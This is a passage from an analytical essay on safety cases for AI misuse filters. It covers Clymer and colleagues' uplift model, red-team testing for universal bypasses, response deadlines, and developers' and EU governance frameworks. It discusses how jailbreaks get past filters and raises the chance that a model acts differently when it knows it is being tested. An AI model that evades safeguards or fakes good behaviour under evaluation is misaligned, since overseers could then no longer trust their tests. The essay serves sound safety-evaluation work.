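|---|---|---|
| Only one pathway matters | Experts' reading of tests of the model's capabilities | Expert judgement |
| The test requests represent what misusers would ask | Experts' assessment | Expert judgement |
| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use | A comparison of the two versions | The filter and other safeguards, plus expert judgement |
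| The testers are at least as capable and motivated as novices | Rules for hiring, pay and access | Test design |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Reasons why faking is unlikely | Expert judgement |
| The estimate of time lost to bans is cautious | A separate test of bans, adjusted by experts | Testing and expert judgement |
| The model of harm doesn't understate the risk | Experts' assessment of its assumptions and inputs | Expert judgement |
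| The estimated risk is below T | Effort curves, converted into expected harm | The filter and other safeguards, plus expert judgement |
| The developer will correct problems within a month | A written policy | Commitment |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Written commitments, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them | Commitment and expert judgement |

The filter's measured performance bears directly on only two of these ten claims, and in both it is combined with other safeguards and expert judgement. Several entries in the published case consist only of the words "expert assessment". A real safety case would need to record who the experts were, what they had read and how far they disagreed.

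The separate test of bans also needs experts, because testers can't lawfully try some ways of getting a new account, such as using a stolen identity. The developer needs to run this test only once for each set of identity checks.

Daily retraining complicates the third row. A tester who finds a universal bypass could get every request answered in an afternoon, while a real novice might use only a few answers a day and lose the bypass at the next update. In the test, the developer therefore updates the safeguards after every three answered requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner. This represents real conditions only if novices can't use more than three answers a day, which experts again have to judge. Because the filter changes daily, the result applies to the process of finding and fixing bypasses, not to a fixed version of the filter.

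The evidence in the last row is the weakest. Clymer and colleagues consider who outside the company might remove the safeguards, but a flag in Anthropic's own software caused the 11-month gap that Constantin reported. A filter also protects a model only when it runs on the developer's servers, since anyone who stole the model's parameters could run it without the filter. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for such theft to exclude sophisticated insiders, who could pass a stolen model on to novices.

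### From extra effort to expected harm

To turn effort into harm, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. It compares the expected damage with and without the assistant. For either situation,

expected damage per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of serious attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on an attempt, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across people with different amounts of patience. An attempt counts as serious if a novice spends more than two weeks on it.

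The assistant's contribution, or uplift, is

U = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt − aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt.

The curve p_post applies to the assistant with its safeguards and p_none to a world without the assistant. (The paper prints a different curve in its formula for a world without the assistant, evidently by mistake.) A third curve, p_pre, applies to the assistant without safeguards. Experts estimate p_pre from tests of the model's capabilities, and the red-team results then convert it into p_post:

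p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Here r is the number of requests a person has had answered, Q is the number they would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time, in days, they need to get past the safeguards for all r requests. The equation means that safeguards delay the r answers by E(r) days but don't make them any less useful, so the person's chance of success after r answers is the same with or without safeguards.

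Suppose a malware project takes 40 requests and a person makes two a day. Without safeguards, the project takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds one day per request, the total delay, E(40), is 40 days and the project takes 60. The chance of success after 60 days with safeguards is the same as after 20 days without them. The safeguards' benefit comes from people who would work for 20 days but give up before 60.

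To quantify that benefit, suppose there are 100 attempts a year, everyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success, nobody succeeds before finishing, and each success causes $10 million of damage. The limit T is $10 million a year. All the numbers below are invented, including how many people persist.

| Situation | Days to finish | Attempts that last that long | Expected damage per year | Uplift |
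|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 2 | $2 million | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 50 | $50 million | $48 million |
| Safeguards that cost one day per request | 60 | 10 | $10 million | $8 million |
| Safeguards with a universal bypass that takes four days to find | 24 | 45 | $45 million | $43 million |

The third row meets the limit, but the fourth does not. In the fourth row, the person spends four days finding a bypass and then uses it for every request, so E(40) is only four days. One tester reported spending 30 hours, roughly four working days, on a high-risk bypass of Anthropic's newest filter. The result therefore depends on whether the person must spend time evading the filter again for each new request. Daily retraining is meant to make this necessary, but it works only on bypasses that the developer learns about.

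This calculation doesn't use the filter's miss rate. A developer who knows only that the filter misses 5% of harmful requests can't work out E(r), because a filter with that miss rate could take an afternoon or months to bypass.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

Most inputs to the uplift model are unrelated to the filter. Experts estimate how many people try, how much damage a success does and how long people persist. In the example, if 20 people instead of 10 would keep trying for 60 days, the uplift rises from $8 million to $18 million and the system fails, even though the filter is just as strong. More red-teaming could not settle which number of people is right.

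Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and admit that some are false, though they believe developers can make all of them conservative. Two look especially fragile. The first is that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that attempts are independent. But news of a bypass could attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and it would help all of them at once. The second is that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. A capable assistant might enable a novice to do more damage than they could have done alone, however long they worked, and a developer would have to allow for this by raising D or the success curve.

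Applying the equation literally can also overstate how well the safeguards work. If evasion took three days per request, the project would take 140 days, longer than the 120 days it takes with no assistant. The equation would then give a negative uplift, implying that the assistant reduces risk. Counting the uplift as zero is more sensible, because people can always work without the assistant.

Conservative inputs help protect against optimism, but their effects multiply. If experts double the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, the estimated uplift becomes eight times as high, or $64 million. Clymer and colleagues worry that evaluations this cautious would "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. A developer can reduce the problem by giving both a best estimate and a cautious estimate for each input, so that reviewers can see how much of the total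 comes from caution.

### The one-month rule

The hypothetical developer follows three policies: it releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T, keeps testing the safeguards after release, and corrects any predicted breach of the limit within a month. The later tests include searching social media and black markets for bypasses, as a malicious user might. If the developer can't repair the safeguards in time, it restricts access to the assistant.

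Clymer and colleagues chose a month arbitrarily and used a simulation to check whether it was short enough. In the simulation, novices begin their attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a universal bypass makes all the safeguards useless. Those partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster, unprotected pace. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because each attempt takes a long time. The developer would therefore have two months to notice the bypass and one to respond.

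The month starts only when the developer identifies the problem, which can be long after somebody finds the bypass and the danger begins. A lapse that goes unnoticed for 11 months, like the one at Anthropic, would make the rule ineffective even if the developer then responded within an hour. The simulation also assumes that publishing a bypass doesn't change how many people try, which is doubtful for the same reason as before.

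Projects in the invented example are shorter, so there is less slack. If damage ran at the unprotected rate for one month of the year, the uplift would be

(11/12) × $8 million + (1/12) × $48 million ≈ $11.3 million,

which is over the limit. This developer would need a faster response or stronger safeguards to begin with. A written policy is also weak evidence that the response will happen on time. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising it before release, and a timed drill would give reviewers something to check.

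### When a few answers are enough

The argument relies on the effort of evading safeguards adding up over many requests. Suppose a harmful project needs only two answers and takes one day without safeguards. If evasion takes the same effort as before, the project takes three days with them. Almost anyone prepared to spend one day would probably spend three, so the safeguards prevent very little. Such a project also falls outside the model, which counts only attempts that take more than two weeks.

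If someone can do serious damage within days of finding a bypass, a one-month response is too late, and a one-day response might be too. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open question. They also expect difficulty where there are many routes to harm, because no list of test requests can cover them all. They suggest testing tasks that are unusually easy or close to innocent uses. If testers can't get those answered, they probably can't get the others answered either.

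This form of argument therefore suits long projects with severe consequences, such as building a weapon, better than most of what a chat service has to block. One convincing fraudulent email may take a single request. For frequent harms that are individually small, a developer can make a simpler calculation from the miss rate:

expected damage = harmful requests × miss rate × share of misses that lead to harm × damage per case.

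The invented chat service receives 36,500 harmful requests a year, and its filter misses 5% of them, or about 1,825. If one miss in ten led to a fraud that cost someone $1,000, the damage would be about $180,000 a year, less whatever damage the same people would have done without the service. A few unusual misses would not change this estimate much, because no single one is disastrous. But the estimate no longer holds if users learn to get past the filter at will.

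### What developers publish

Anthropic's published argument for its first filters to block help with weapons does not estimate harm. The argument concerns AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that the company first applied to its model Claude Opus 4. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), ASL-3 is meant to make models "harder to use for catastrophic harm" and to prevent theft of their parameters. In the accompanying deployment report, Anthropic calls universal bypasses the most concerning techniques and argues that its filters and other measures meet the ASL-3 standard.

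In terms of the misuse case, this argument is about effort. Anthropic would need something like the uplift model to turn it into a claim about harm.

Anthropic's newer risk reports are closer to a full safety case. In a 2026 report, Anthropic examines threats separately, including the production of novel chemical and biological weapons. It sets out who might cause the harm, what the models can do and what protections exist, and then assesses the overall risk. It also discusses how available universal bypasses are and how it deals with them. Anthropic states its conclusions as ratings in words. For example, Constantin reports that it raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Readers can see that the rating rose, but not how much worse the risk could get before it became unacceptable.

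Anthropic has committed more firmly to keeping its filters than to showing that they are enough. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the third version of the company's safety policy, Anthropic unconditionally commits to keeping at least ASL-3 protections, including filters, on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It also recommends that all frontier developers provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but it has made no commitment to provide one that holds regardless of what its competitors do.

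OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* instead allows the release of a model with high capability in a dangerous field only when its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm from cyberattacks. The evidence includes the jailbreak results, tighter limits for accounts that seem risky, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

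"Sufficiently" sets the threshold here, as T does in the misuse case, but without a number an outside reviewer can't check whether the evidence meets it. OpenAI's argument covers harm from both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions, whereas the misuse case rules out every pathway except malicious users. A filter that screens users' requests does little to prevent unauthorised actions by the model. For those, OpenAI relies on alignment training and on monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions.

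### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, cover training runs, not filters. They propose that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

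*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes several proposed procedures that would improve a safety case for a filter. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk in a "dissent report", and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of safety and research, each of whom can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the evidence.

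Training also pauses automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time. An equivalent rule for a filter could restrict access to the model when the filter fails to block planted test requests and no engineer responds within an hour. This rule would be better evidence of a timely response than the written one-month policy, because engineers could test it by triggering the alert.

Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognise tests and behave differently during them. This matters to the misuse case, which includes the claim that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues supported that claim partly by observing in 2025 that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. A developer would have to check this again for each new model.

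### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. Companies can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs has to give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. In it, the company has to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

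The company therefore has to justify the remaining risk, so a report that gave only a filter's miss rate would not be enough. The second requirement resembles the expiry condition in a well-formed claim about a filter, and a published universal bypass would be an obvious example to list. But the Code doesn't give a value for T. Each company sets and explains its own criteria for acceptable risk, which leaves the AI Office to judge whether they are strict enough.

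OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and a similar Californian law. The framework covers models OpenAI has released and, for some risks, models it uses only internally. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, and will revise them sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Six months is a reasonable interval for capabilities that change with each release, but it is much too long for evidence about a filter, which needs its own triggers for review.

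### A criticism from safety engineering

In March 2026, three researchers at the University of York, including Ibrahim Habli, who also worked on the BIG argument, objected that safety cases for frontier AI had departed from the practice on which they were supposedly based. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* mainly criticizes the proposals of Buhl and colleagues and an earlier framework by Clymer and others. Both groups cite the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power to justify using them for AI. The York researchers argue that this justification fails unless AI developers also adopt the methods behind that record.

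Its main criticism is that these proposals concentrate on the moment of release. In them, the argument for safety is that testers found nothing wrong with the system, whereas aircraft engineers argue from decisions made throughout development, with testing as one step among many. Safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce the remaining risk, and finally name a person responsible for accepting the rest. They also keep a log of hazards from the start of the project. A safety case written only at the end can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

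The paper also criticizes arguments that place evidence directly under a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. It finds this fault in a published template on cyberattacks. The misuse case has the same fault in the places where "expert assessment" is the only support for a claim.

The main complaint does not fit the misuse case very well after release, because continued testing and the response rule are central to the argument. It fits better before release, because the case takes a dangerous model as given and assesses whether safeguards can contain it. Clymer and colleagues mention removing dangerous material from the training data or erasing the knowledge afterwards as alternatives, but not as part of the argument. They point out that much of the material also has harmless uses and that researchers have found ways around current methods of erasure. Those are good reasons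 not to rely on either method alone, but a York-style case would still have to record what the developer tried and why it stopped there before crediting the filter with reducing the remaining risk.

The comparison with aircraft is also limited. An engineer can often explain how a design decision makes an engine safer, while developers usually have to run tests to find out how a training decision affects a filter or a language model. A thorough record of development would improve the safety case, but it couldn't replace the red-team evidence. The York paper itself expects many quantitative methods from safety engineering to be hard to apply to frontier AI.

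The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom the paper cites, raises a more fundamental objection. He thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. A team that has to argue for safety may well look harder for support than for problems. The York researchers share part of this worry, but they want better safety cases, built from evidence about risk that developers collect throughout a project.

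Defenders of safety cases can reply that developers will make release decisions anyway, and that an explicit argument exposes the assumptions behind those decisions. Buhl and colleagues ask only that developers be able to explain why they consider their systems safe enough. Clymer and colleagues also believe that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but they warn readers to be careful when a conclusion depends heavily on the model's details.

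The malware example supports this reply. Without the calculation, two reviewers might argue at length about whether one extra day per request is "strong" protection. The calculation shows them that the decision depends on whether 10 or 20 people in 100 would keep going for two months, so they can look for evidence about that or demand a larger margin. This benefit disappears if the developer reports only the final $8 million, because reviewers then can't see that the precise figure rests on a guess.
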